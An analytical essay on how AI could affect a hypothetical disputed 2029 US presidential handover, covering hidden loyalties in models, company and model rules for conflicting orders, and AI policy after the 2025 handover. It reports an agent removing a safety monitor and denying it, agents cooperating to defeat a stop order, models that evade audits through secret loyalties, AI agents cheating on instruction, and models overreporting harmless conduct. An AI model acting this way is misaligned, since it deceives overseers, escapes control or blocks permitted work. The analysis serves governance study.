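An AI system with a hidden loyalty would appear to serve its users while advancing someone else's interests. Davidson and colleagues think an AI company's leaders are best placed to create one, particularly after AI has replaced the employees who might notice. The compromised system could then help build later systems with the same loyalty, which could eventually be used in government and the armed forces.

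*AI Integrity* (2026), a report on defending against such tampering, warns that executives could face "unprecedented temptation or pressure" when capabilities jump. Senior leaders can often override security controls and have plausible reasons for unusual access. A milestone on 12 December 2028 would be such a jump, and it would come before the executives knew which candidate would soon be regulating them.

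*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes an experiment in which auditors tried to detect hidden loyalties that researchers had built into test models of three sizes, without looking inside the models. Auditors did better once they knew whom a model was serving, but they still missed most cases. Checks of the training data reliably found the planted examples. An auditor in a disputed election would at least have a short list of people the model might be serving, but would need the company to hand over its training records to check the data.

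Davidson himself sees large practical obstacles to giving AI systems hidden loyalties. He told AXRP that someone could expose a hidden loyalty years later by running a new test on stored weights. Armed forces will also use hundreds of different AI systems, and one company might be unable to control them all. And executives could not be certain that a system they had trained to deceive others was working for them. Hidden loyalties are also harder to achieve than open ones because a president who publicly demands obedient AI has no secret to protect.

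A suspicion that a company had built its AI models to favour one side could do harm in a disputed election even if it were false. The other side might reject any evidence the models had helped to check, and nobody could quickly prove the suspicion wrong.

### Exclusive access

Access to the best AI could narrow to fewer people. Rising costs may force some companies to stop competing, the first company to automate its research may get far ahead of the others, or a government may merge the leading projects into one. Inside a company, once AI does the research, hundreds of employees lose their main reason to use the strongest models. A few executives or senior officials could then be the only people with access.

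In an election dispute, the side with more advanced AI could prepare better legal arguments than its opponents, predict legislators' actions more accurately, and write more persuasive messages. Davidson told the podcast AXRP that two recent studies, as he remembered them, had found AI to be near the top percentile of humans at persuasion. He expected skill at political strategy to come later because it is much harder to train.

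Singh's theory suggests another use for AI. Davidson and colleagues describe a military in which most officers take advice from the same AI system. Whoever controlled that system could use it to tell them all that one side had already won, much as coup plotters once did by radio.

Davidson thought the most obvious use of exclusive access was to help a leader get loyal AI adopted elsewhere, and called it unclear whether exclusive access would be enough on its own. In the invented case, the California company has exclusive access from the first day, and the outgoing president has legal means to demand some of it. The challenger and the courts have no access, so the new models give an advantage to the incumbent and the company's leaders unless someone shares the models.

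When asked, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10% and called the number "very made up". The estimate covers every route to such a coup and specifies no time frame, so it can't be used as the chance that a disputed handover in 2029 would end in one.

### Consolidation without a coup

An incumbent can also become very hard to remove without doing anything that looks like a coup. In *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) distinguish a successful coup, which displaces the executive, from authoritarian consolidation, in which leaders or security services use AI to narrow political competition and avoid accountability. They consider consolidation "probably more plausible". Democracies now decay more often through leaders extending their own powers than through classic coups, and consolidation does not require AI systems to act together against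 the government.

This is a judgement drawn from research on democratic decline. The paper's analysis covers a narrower problem, whether a civilian government can stop an AI workload once AI agents run the data centres. In its example, there are five agents, each with a few permissions, and a lawful order to stop a risky military workload. From the normal starting point, no agent can defeat the order alone. But 10 of the 31 possible combinations of agents can, even though each agent does only what its own rules allow.

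In one such combination, a planning agent marks the workload as critical, a cyber-defence agent flags that the official who ordered the work stopped is missing from the command roster, and a third agent restarts the work because the flag has cancelled the order. During a disputed succession, people would disagree about who belongs on the roster. If it still named the old president's appointees a minute after noon on 20 January, the system might reject a lawful order from the new government without anyone planning it. One of Sahoo and Shenk's remedies is to record a stop order where the agents can't change or cancel it.

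These results were worked out by hand, without code or experiments. According to the paper, nobody has observed the full sequence in practice. The closest real incident was in July 2026, when OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated through shared infrastructure and pooled what they had found. This was evidence that agents can combine their efforts unexpectedly, but no government lost control of its computers.

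AI could also help a leader consolidate power in more ordinary ways. Davidson and colleagues note that governments have many legal powers they rarely use because they lack staff. Cheap AI labour could let a leader investigate every opponent's taxes and permits while leaving allies alone. Each investigation might be lawful, so officials would lack the obvious moment to refuse together that a coordination game requires. The end of a presidential term does provide such a moment, so a president who hoped to consolidate power gradually would do better to start well before the election, or after winning it.

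### When refusing to leave pays

A simple model shows how AI could change an incumbent's decision. The numbers are invented and serve only as an illustration. Let *q* be the chance that an attempt to stay in office succeeds, *W* the value of keeping power, *C* the cost of failure and *L* the value of leaving peacefully. Refusing to leave pays if

*q*·*W* − (1 − *q*)·*C* > *L*

which is the same as *q* > (*L* + *C*) / (*W* + *C*).

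Suppose that keeping power is worth 100 to an incumbent and that trying and failing to keep it, which could mean prison, is worth −100. A safe retirement, with a fair chance for the party at the next election, is worth 40. The incumbent should then try to stay only if the chance of success is above 140/200, or 0.70. If control of frontier AI raises the value of keeping power to 300, the threshold falls to 140/400, or 0.35.

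A lower threshold changes nothing if the chance of success is only 5%, as it might be in a country where the army and the courts are sure to refuse. AI becomes much more dangerous if it raises *q* as well as *W*, and all three risk factors could do that. According to Singh's theory, *q* can also change very suddenly, because it depends on what people expect of one another.

The model also applies to a challenger deciding whether to accept defeat and to a company leader deciding whether to stay neutral. For them, *L* is the value of conceding or staying neutral, which falls if they fear what the other side will do.

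| Who decides | What they expect | *W* | *C* | *L* | Threshold for *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | Ordinary stakes | 100 | 100 | 40 | 0.70 |
| Incumbent | AI makes the office far more valuable | 300 | 100 | 40 | 0.35 |
| Incumbent | The same, but the losing side shares the benefits | 300 | 100 | 180 | 0.70 |
| Challenger | The winner will use AI to win every later election | 100 | 100 | −20 | 0.40 |
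| Company leader | One claimant will take over the company | 100 | 100 | −40 | 0.30 |

A challenger who fears that the other candidate will use AI to stay in power for good has more reason to fight on, whether or not the fear is justified. If both candidates fear this, both have more reason to fight on, and each will see the other's preparations as proof. An AI company's leader who fears a takeover might lend the company's best models to the friendlier claimant, which would give the other claimant a reason to seize the company.

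Assurances to the loser can undo the effect. In the third row, leaving is worth 180 because the losing side keeps access to AI, a share in overseeing it and a real chance at the next election. Without these assurances, the punishment would have to rise from 100 to about 567 to bring the threshold back to 0.70, and the harsher punishment would give an incumbent who had already started resisting more reason to continue.

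Real leaders don't add up scores like this, and many would never consider an illegal attempt. Others might try only if an easy opportunity appeared. Davidson and colleagues think many potential plotters are opportunists of this kind, so limits on access could prevent most attempts even if a determined leader could eventually remove the limits.

### Whether AI really favours whoever holds it

All of this assumes that AI gives its holder a large advantage over everyone else. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, describe how widely experts differ on that. One camp expects the first to build superintelligence to gain overwhelming power, which Amadori and colleagues say would make "snap coups" possible inside the winning country. Another expects AI to replace a great deal of human work without letting anyone dominate their rivals. (A third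 thinks that people would lose control of superintelligence altogether, in which case the plotter would not hold power for long either.)

Even if the first camp is right about the technology, armed forces may be slow to adopt it. New equipment takes years to buy and test, and commanders have good reason to distrust a robot that might turn on them. Davidson and colleagues reply that military competition or a crisis could rush deployment.

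The Pentagon has adopted AI quickly for office work since 2025. In July of that year it gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and in December it opened a chatbot service to about three million staff. In its 2026 dispute with Anthropic, officials wanted fewer limits on use than the company would accept. But robots that could replace soldiers would require much more advanced technology than chatbots that summarise documents. AI that advises officers and officials could be widespread by January 2029, though an automated army is very unlikely to decide a handover of power then.

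The number of companies with similar models also matters. Davidson told AXRP that even two independent developers would reduce the danger a good deal. Each could check the other's models for hidden loyalties, and the armed forces could let one company's AI control a robot while another's could shut it down. The Pentagon's four contracts are a modest step in that direction. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to the leading American models with relatively little computing power, which suggests that followers can catch up.

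But companies with similar products on the market may not have similar models in private, since laboratories can hold back their best ones, as they did in 2026. A small lead could also grow quickly. In the 2025 report, Davidson estimated a 40% chance that software improvements alone would produce three years' worth of progress in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. In that case, a rival four months behind would end up about three years behind in capability.

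On the invented dates, those four months would run from 12 December to the middle of April. If progress came evenly, the company would have gained about one extra year of progress by inauguration day and would build most of its lead afterwards. The advantage would therefore become overwhelming during the dispute only if the dispute ran past inauguration day into the spring.

AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, also objected that other people could use powerful AI to stop the plotters. Davidson agreed that this works when both sides have comparable systems, but said it fails if one side has far better models. It may also fail if the government owns the machines, because a private citizen with an equally good model can't install it on the army's robots.

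Defenders have one advantage in a coordination game, which is that they don't need to defeat a plotter's forces if they can show everyone that the outcome is still open. Sahoo and Shenk mention the failed Turkish coup of 2016, when the government kept enough channels of communication to contest the plotters' claim that they had won. AI could help a court or a governor spot a forged announcement and answer it within minutes. In the 2026 audit experiments, however, outsiders with the kind of access they would usually have mostly failed to find hidden loyalties.

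AI could also help settle the dispute itself. After a close election, officials have to compare signatures, look for duplicate registrations and trace missing ballots, while judges read thousands of pages in a few days. In the invented case, judges have only six days to rule. Tools that finished the factual work in an afternoon would leave most of that time for the legal questions. People could also infer from a quick and credible answer what everyone else was likely to accept.

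The losing side might not believe an AI's answer. Court rulings did not end the dispute over the 2020 election. Judges also have reason to be careful with AI, since two American federal judges withdrew faulty orders in 2025 that staff had prepared with it. Both campaigns would probably have to approve any counting tool before the election, and officials would need paper ballots to check its results.

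Courts and legislatures will also keep working at a human pace. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that political institutions have rigid schedules, which could lag behind as technology speeds up. It quotes Robert Kennedy, who helped manage the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Kennedy believed that if the government had been forced to decide within 24 hours, it would have taken a quite different course, "filled with far more risks".

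## What AI companies and their models would do under conflicting orders

If two claimants to the presidency sent orders to an AI company on the afternoon of 20 January 2029, its staff would have to respond before any court had ruled on who was president. They could serve one claimant, both or neither. Officials might also send requests directly to a model they already used at work. The model's training would then shape its answer, and the company's staff might not hear about the request for days.

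### Who can open or close access

A chief executive can usually order staff to release, restrict or withdraw a model, and the board can replace the chief executive. The staff who carry out these orders include security staff who guard the weights, engineers who set what each account may do, and a policy team that suspends customers who break the terms of use. Any of them could refuse or stall, and an engineer with the right passwords could widen access without asking anyone.

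In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (April 2025), Stix, Pistillo and colleagues wrote that there appeared to be no governance of the models companies use internally. They proposed tiers of access based on what each person needs, and two bodies in each company to supervise internal use. They also proposed that companies tell selected government agencies what their internal models can do. During a disputed handover of power, a company would first have to work out who spoke for those agencies.

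A company's formal leaders can lose control of it quickly. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's main supplier of computing power, and Altman returned within five days. Company leaders who backed a claimant to the presidency against their staff's wishes might be forced out almost as quickly as that board was.

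Contracts give a company some reason to carry on as before. A federal contract is with the government, so it survives a change of president. Only a contracting officer, normally a career official, can change its terms. The company could keep providing what it already provided and ask that officer to confirm any new request. A claimant could replace the officer, but that would take time and leave a record.

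Cloud providers can also cut off customers. In January 2021, after the storming of the Capitol, Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with Trump supporters, saying Parler had failed to remove threats of violence. Parler sued, but on 21 January a judge refused to order Amazon to restore service, and the site was offline for about five weeks. An AI company that rents its data centres could lose access to them in the same way if their owner favoured the other claimant.

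The company has the least control over copies of its models on government machines. Anthropic told a court in March 2026 that it could not switch off or alter a model running on the Pentagon's classified systems, because updates needed approval from the government and its cloud provider. Whoever controlled the Pentagon on 20 January could therefore keep using the models already there, even if the company refused to supply new ones.

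### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic refused a demand from the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The dates up to the appeals ruling come mainly from the court's opinion, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

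| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January | Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts |
| 24 February | Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term |
| 26 February | Anthropic refused |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally found that using Claude posed a significant supply chain risk |
| 6 March | The department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |
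| 27 August | A federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation |
| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington upheld another, by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case |

A supply-chain-risk designation lets the department exclude a supplier from the department's systems and from the work contractors do for it. The department had used two separate legal powers, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. The San Francisco judge called the designation challenged there "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In Washington, a majority of the judges found "ample support" for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk.

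The Pentagon has a serious argument that a commander can't plan around a tool if its supplier may object to how it is used. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, read the ruling as confirming that the military need not rely on such a supplier. Anthropic replied in its petition for rehearing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. The full court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

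The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is good evidence that an AI company will sometimes refuse its own government and accept the consequences. The government used its buying power to punish Anthropic, but did not use the compulsory powers it might have claimed over the model. It could also buy from other companies, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day Hegseth's deadline expired. A claimant to the presidency who was refused by one company could also turn to another.

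The courts were slow. The Washington ruling came 206 days after Hegseth's finding and 23 days after the 180-day removal period had ended. A delay of the same length starting on inauguration day, 20 January 2029, would last until 14 August. Anthropic won a temporary order from the San Francisco judge within a month, but in April the Washington court declined to suspend the other designation, so for most of the year the company had relief from only one of the two courts.

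Throughout the dispute, everyone agreed that Hegseth was the defence secretary and that the courts could decide whether he had broken the law. If there were rival claimants, either might punish the company later, so its leaders would have a reason to guess who will win. An "any lawful use" term would not help them, because each claimant would call their own request lawful and the term does not settle whose lawyers are right.

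### The written rules for Claude and GPT

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its models to behave, and Anthropic uses it in training. The passage most relevant to a disputed succession says Claude should refuse to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. The law review essay *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* treats this encouragement of refusal as the document's most striking feature. Anthropic's reason is that AI could replace people who might refuse, which is also the concern behind fears of an AI-enabled coup.

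Anthropic's constitution offers three tests of legitimacy. The process test is whether someone gained power in a way that people widely recognise as fair, or through fraud, coercion or evasion of constitutional limits. The accountability test is whether courts, elections or other checks can still contest or undo what that person does. The third test is openness, and concealing an action counts against it. Anthropic does not need to list every way of stealing an election, because these tests apply however the election was stolen.

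Anthropic's constitution for Claude bans it outright from helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, but the ban applies only to flagrant cases. A disputed succession in which both sides have plausible legal arguments probably isn't one, so Claude would have to use its judgement. The constitution covers only Anthropic's general-access models, and a specialised model for a government customer might follow different rules.

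Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts the rules of action in OpenAI's *Model Spec* with Anthropic's focus on character and virtue, and thinks the October 2026 revision widened the gap. The revision did not change the red lines. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), these include the principle that "Humanity should be in control of how AI is used", and bans on using the models for persecution, mass surveillance or "eroding participation in civic processes".

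The October version warns that a model that privately decides what society should choose "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". The model, which OpenAI now calls GPT, may point out what a person has overlooked but should leave the decision to them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) similarly argues for a fixed order of authority because a model that picked which instructions to obey would be ruling on moral questions.

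The October revision also added a principle on human oversight that no user or developer can override. GPT must cooperate when authorised people monitor, correct, replace or stop it, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), a Japanese news report comparing the old and new texts. GPT must treat its judgement as fallible even when it feels certain, and not put it above the legitimate decisions of those responsible for governance, though it can object through proper channels.

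Anthropic and OpenAI both want people to be able to stop their models, and both rely on the word "legitimate". Anthropic gives Claude some criteria for judging legitimacy and some responsibility for applying them. OpenAI gives GPT less room to judge. This approach makes GPT's behaviour easier to predict but depends more on the right people being in charge.

### Two acting secretaries and one model

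Suppose, as in the earlier example, that two people each claim to be acting commerce secretary on 20 January 2029. Both still have accounts on the department's AI assistant, which is built on a commercial model. In separate conversations, each asks it to explain who is lawfully president, to draft an order giving the Pentagon access to the California company's new model, and to cancel the logins for the other claimant's staff. The table gives one reading of how the rules would apply.

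| Request | Under Anthropic's constitution | Under OpenAI's Model Spec | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the law | Give both the same even-handed answer | Give both an objective answer | What to say about facts the model can't check |
| Draft the order | Probably help both, since a court can still review it | Probably help both, as with other office work | Whether a draft already helps an unlawful claimant |
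| Cancel the other side's logins | Probably refuse, or ask for a human decision | Depends on whom the system's operator has authorised | Who the operator is when both claim the department |

The two sides disagree about whether the process was fair. In the earlier example, candidate B's official would say that Congress had evaded the constitution by discarding a state's votes, and candidate A's official would say the same of anyone who ignored Congress. The accountability test is more useful because it concerns the effect of the action, whoever is right about the election. Cancelling logins, for example, could stop the other side from going to court or warning staff.

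OpenAI ranks its own rules above instructions from developers who build applications, and developers' instructions above those from users. Both officials are users. A later instruction in a conversation replaces an earlier one at the same level, so if the two officials shared a conversation, the assistant might follow whoever typed last. A developer's instruction to recognise only A's staff would outrank anything B's official typed. A technician with access to the assistant's settings could therefore decide which side it obeys across the whole department.

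An official might also describe the cancelled logins as a drill. OpenAI's new text partly addresses this by requiring GPT to treat the side effects of its actions as real, even in an apparent simulation, unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise. That requirement doesn't apply if the official gives such an instruction.

The model may not have reliable information about who won the election. If its training data stopped in the summer of 2028, all its information about the count would come from searches or from documents its users supplied, and either side could supply a forged ruling. In the 2025 text, OpenAI told its model to do nothing when two of its highest rules conflict, but as with military AI, doing nothing would help whichever side had already acted.

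### AI that follows the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and Winter, 2025) proposes that developers design AI agents to refuse to break an important set of laws, even when the people they work for order it. The paper warns that agents could otherwise become "AI henchmen", which serve their masters loyally and break the law whenever that is useful. The threat of prison restrains human officials who receive illegal orders, but that restraint would disappear as AI agents replaced them. The paper suggests giving AI agents legal duties without making them legal persons, and requiring law-following designs in high-stakes roles, especially in government.

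The proposal would work well against many plots. An agent that knew the president's term ended at noon would reject orders after that from someone who refused to leave office. It would also refuse to forge election returns or ignore a final court order, without needing a theory of good government. Legislatures write the rules and judges interpret them, which partly answers the worry that companies would invent political principles for their models.

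The difficulty begins when the law itself is in dispute. One approach would be for an agent to predict what a court would decide and weigh the harm from each kind of mistake. Let *p* be the chance that an order is lawful, *h* the harm from carrying out an unlawful order and *d* the harm from refusing a lawful one. Carrying out the order causes less expected harm if

*p* > *h* / (*h* + *d*)

An agent might think that A has a 70% chance of being the lawful president and B has a 30% chance. If *h* is 1 and *d* is 4 for a routine draft, the threshold is 0.2 and the agent helps both. If *h* is 9 and *d* is 1 for an irreversible transfer of model weights, the threshold is 0.9 and the agent refuses both. Only one of them can be the lawful president, so the two chances can't add up to more than 1, and any threshold of at least 0.5 keeps the agent from obeying both.

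The numbers are invented, and it is hard to decide who would choose the real ones. If one company's model gave A 70% and another's gave A 95%, the second would hand over the weights that the first was protecting. If judges declined to rule, the agent would have no ruling to predict and would have to decide whether holding the office in practice was enough.

### How models behave in tests

There seems to be no published test in which rival claimants to one office ask the same model for help. The closest experiments concern dishonesty and wrongdoing at work, where the stakes are much lower.

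*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 people. Participants could earn more by misreporting die rolls or income, and in some studies they instructed a human or an AI agent to report for them. The AI agents followed instructions to cheat outright much more often than the human agents did. Specific bans on the dishonest act reduced the AI agents' compliance more than general appeals to ethics did. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and cheating for a small payment is very different from helping with a coup, but the result supports the fear that AI will do what some people would refuse to. It also suggests that a specific rule about disputed successions might work better than a general value.

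Models can also object to harmless conduct. In 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool that uses AI to test other models, and tried it on 14 models with 111 starting scenarios. In some scenarios, a model working inside an invented organisation came across apparent wrongdoing. Models sometimes tried to report conduct that the scenario made plainly harmless, such as dumping clean water into the sea. A model that reacts to a situation because it resembles wrongdoing might mistake a lawful but unusual handover of power for a coup.

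Data on ordinary use are little help in predicting how AI companies and their models would respond to conflicting orders. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 0.002% broke the company's election rules, which would be around five conversations. That figure measures how often people made such requests and doesn't show how often Claude refused them. Someone trying to seize power would also be unlikely to use a consumer app.

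Neither company promises that its models will follow its rules. Anthropic warns that Claude "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals", and OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Constantin (2026) reported OpenAI's admission in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, a week after OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Tests might also miss a hidden loyalty in a model.

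Researchers could test the succession case fairly cheaply by giving a model the same request hundreds of times while swapping the claimants' parties and varying the strength of their legal claims. Ideally, the model's answers would depend on the law and not on the claimants' parties. The test could also include forged court rulings to show how easily they mislead the model.

### Whether a company should choose between claimants

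One argument for letting companies refuse unlawful orders is that other people already do. A general who ignores such an order also judges who holds authority, and few people call that general an unelected arbiter. A company that kept serving a president whose term had ended would be taking part in the seizure of power. Its continued help would also help decide who held power, since others choosing a side would take it as a sign that the claimant was winning.

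But a company's refusal differs from a soldier's in scale. Thousands of officers and officials make separate decisions, and a few bad judgements among them usually don't matter. A chief executive could withdraw the equivalent of thousands of workers with one decision, which makes a company's refusal powerful but also makes its mistakes dangerous. Letting the model decide doesn't restore the variety of separate judgements if every copy reasons in the same way.

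Critics of Anthropic's constitution have made related complaints. *The Code Is Not the Law* (Klaassen and Schroeder, 2026) argues that its language of constitutions and virtue hides who has power over the model and who answers for it. Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* objects that Claude gets a professional's discretion but has no licence that can be revoked and no liability for bad decisions. Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* points out that the text does not settle who may change it. A company could, for example, revise its definition of legitimacy in December 2028, after learning which candidate wanted to regulate the company more heavily.

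The nearest precedent for companies acting in a disputed handover is from January 2021. Facebook suspended Donald Trump's account on 7 January, at least until the end of the transition, and Twitter permanently banned him the next day. Supporters of these decisions thought they reduced the risk of further violence. Critics, including the German chancellor Angela Merkel, objected that private companies should not decide whether an elected leader could speak on their platforms. Both companies later restored his accounts. Trump could still reach the public in other ways, but a claimant to office who lost access to the most capable AI might find no replacement for it.

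A company could limit its discretion by publishing a rule well before the election. It might promise to accept the winner that Congress declares unless a court orders otherwise, to continue existing services, and to make no irreversible transfers while a case is pending. It could also offer both sides the same limited access, much as the transition law gives both candidates office space and briefings when neither concedes. Equal access to a model is riskier than equal office space, because each side could use the model against the other.

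No rule for handling conflicting orders would be completely neutral. Continuing existing services favours whoever controls the departments, and freezing new services leaves the company as the only user of its best model. Outsiders could at least check that the company kept its promises to both sides. Six METR evaluators already have access similar to an Anthropic employee's, and Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis, as 日本時事新聞 reported in October 2026.

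Whether a company would be protecting the constitution or replacing it depends largely on how much it has to decide for itself. A company needs little political judgement to refuse someone whom the courts have finally ruled against. If it had to choose between two claimants before any ruling, it would need a great deal, and its leaders have no special competence to make that choice. Congress could reduce the problem by setting the rule for companies to follow, though a claimant who rejected Congress's count of the votes might also reject its rule on AI.

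## How a political crisis could change the course of AI development

Chip rules, government testing and international agreements can change when the president does. The best-documented case is the American handover of January 2025. Nobody disputed that election, so it is evidence about an ordinary change of party. A disputed handover would probably add other problems.

In two weeks of January 2025, Joe Biden's administration issued several new AI policies, Donald Trump revoked Biden's main AI order, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that caused American stocks to fall. One way to tell which of these events the handover caused is to ask whether each would have happened at about the same time if Biden's party had won the election.

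### Rules issued in the last week

The most ambitious of the late measures was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department announced on 13 January 2025. Mintz's *Out with a Bang* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes three groups of countries. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely, China and Russia could expect to be refused, and most other countries could buy up to a limit, usually the equivalent of 50,000 advanced chips each. The rule was also the first to restrict exports of model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The restriction covered unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

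The handover very likely determined when this policy was issued, though it did not create it. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the policy had been in development for a long time (Stoddart, 2025, *Biden admin to announce AI rule to 'enhance' national security*). Export rules are exempt from the usual duty to consult the public first, so the Commerce Department could put the rule into effect at once and take comments afterwards. The commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, allowed 120 days for comments and fully expected the next administration to make changes. Companies did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May, which gave the new administration 115 days to reconsider it.

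The haste gave opponents an extra argument. The Washington Times (2025) quoted Ken Glueck, an Oracle executive, who objected to a rule of this size "only days before the change in administration". The semiconductor industry's trade association had already complained about the rule's scope and complexity, an objection that didn't depend on the timing.

Outgoing administrations hurry to finish rules because a successor can abandon a draft without any work but has to do some to remove a finished rule. Rushing is risky because the Congressional Review Act lets a new Congress cancel recent rules by simple majority, and the agency then cannot issue a substantially similar rule unless a new law allows it. A rushed rule can therefore leave a future government with fewer powers than if nobody had issued it. Congress did not cancel the AI Diffusion Rule this way, but it could cancel a late rule in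 January 2029.

Biden's other late measures had mixed fates:

| Measure | Date in January 2025 | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule | 13 | Commerce stopped enforcement in May 2025 and removed most of it in November 2026 |
| Order leasing federal land for AI data centres | 14 | Trump revoked it in July 2025 and issued his own order on data centres |
| Rule making chip factories check their customers | 15 | Commerce kept it and tightened it in November 2026 |
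| Order on cybersecurity | 16 | Trump rewrote parts of it in June 2025 |

All four came within a week of the handover, so lateness alone can't explain why some lasted. The rule on chip factories, which DLA Piper (2025) described as additional due diligence for advanced chips, was meant to keep those chips from China, which both administrations wanted. The AI Diffusion Rule also restricted sales to friendly countries, and Trump's officials opposed that.

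### A rule that nobody enforced

Within hours of taking office, Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, along with dozens of other measures, in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The change of president clearly caused this, since the Republican platform had promised it the previous July. Three days later, as the law firm Faegre Drinker explained, Trump told officials to review everything done under the old order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with American dominance in AI.

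The revocation removed the legal basis for making companies report their safety tests, but testing continued. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed voluntary agreements with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024 and kept working with it after the new administration renamed it.

Ending the AI Diffusion Rule took much longer. Two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status".

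Commerce promised in a press release not to enforce the rule, but a press release can't repeal a regulation. A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, found that the rule was still legally in effect. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) also held that the promise was itself a rule, which Commerce should have sent to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury warned exporters that the government has five years to bring a case over a breach, so the promise did not remove their legal risk.

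The US Commerce Department formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the controls on model weights, on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This was 22 months after the Biden administration issued the rule and 18 months after the Trump administration stopped enforcing it.

The handover explains why the new officials dropped the rule, but not the whole delay in replacing it. They could have repealed it as quickly as their predecessors issued it, and the November 2026 rule took effect the day it was published. They seem to have struggled to decide what should replace the old rule. In March 2026 they withdrew a draft that would have required American approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip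 Permits* (2026). By November they were adding licence requirements for five countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, and restricting data centres abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

The confusion may have had practical effects. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that an enforcement gap of about 18 months might have let Chinese-owned companies abroad buy Nvidia's best chips without a licence. Trump administration officials dispute that any gap existed.

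In a disputed handover, this kind of half-repeal could be much worse. One claimant's commerce secretary might announce that a rule on model weights would no longer be enforced, while the other claimant's secretary promised to prosecute anyone who broke it. A company that relied on the first announcement could face charges years later if the other claimant won.

### Empty posts and stalled bills

On 3 January 2025 Biden listed the officials who would temporarily run the White House science office and the cyber director's office if their heads left. Trump cancelled both lists on 20 January. The Senate confirmed a new head of the export-control bureau 52 days after that, a science adviser after 64 days and a national cyber director after 194. The head of the AI Safety Institute left in February.

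Acting officials kept these offices running, and there is little evidence that the vacancies changed what AI companies did. No company needed those officials' permission to train or release a model. In the autumn of 2025, a 43-day government shutdown sent home much of the staff at the standards institute that houses the AI testing centre, and American companies kept releasing models throughout. Vacancies also occur outside handovers, as when the centre lost its director in July 2026, in the middle of a presidential term.

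The effect of a vacancy depends on whether a company needs official approval to act. If it needs a licence to send a model abroad, an empty office stops the export. Most American AI development can currently proceed unless an official intervenes, so a vacancy would let it continue. A disputed handover would therefore tend to block foreign chip sales more than research at home.

Bills are more fragile than rules because unfinished ones lapse when a new Congress begins. In December 2024, congressional leaders included limits on American investment in Chinese AI and chip companies in a large spending bill. Trump, then president-elect, and Elon Musk attacked the whole bill, mainly over spending, and the shorter version that passed left out the limits. Congress enacted similar limits a year later. The handover probably caused that delay, although a Treasury rule that took effect on 2 January 2025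 already covered many of the same investments.

### DeepSeek and the inauguration

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, with weights anyone could download, and described its performance as on par with OpenAI's o1 (DeepSeek, 2025). A week later, American technology shares fell sharply, and Nvidia alone lost almost $600 billion in value (Fortune, 2025).

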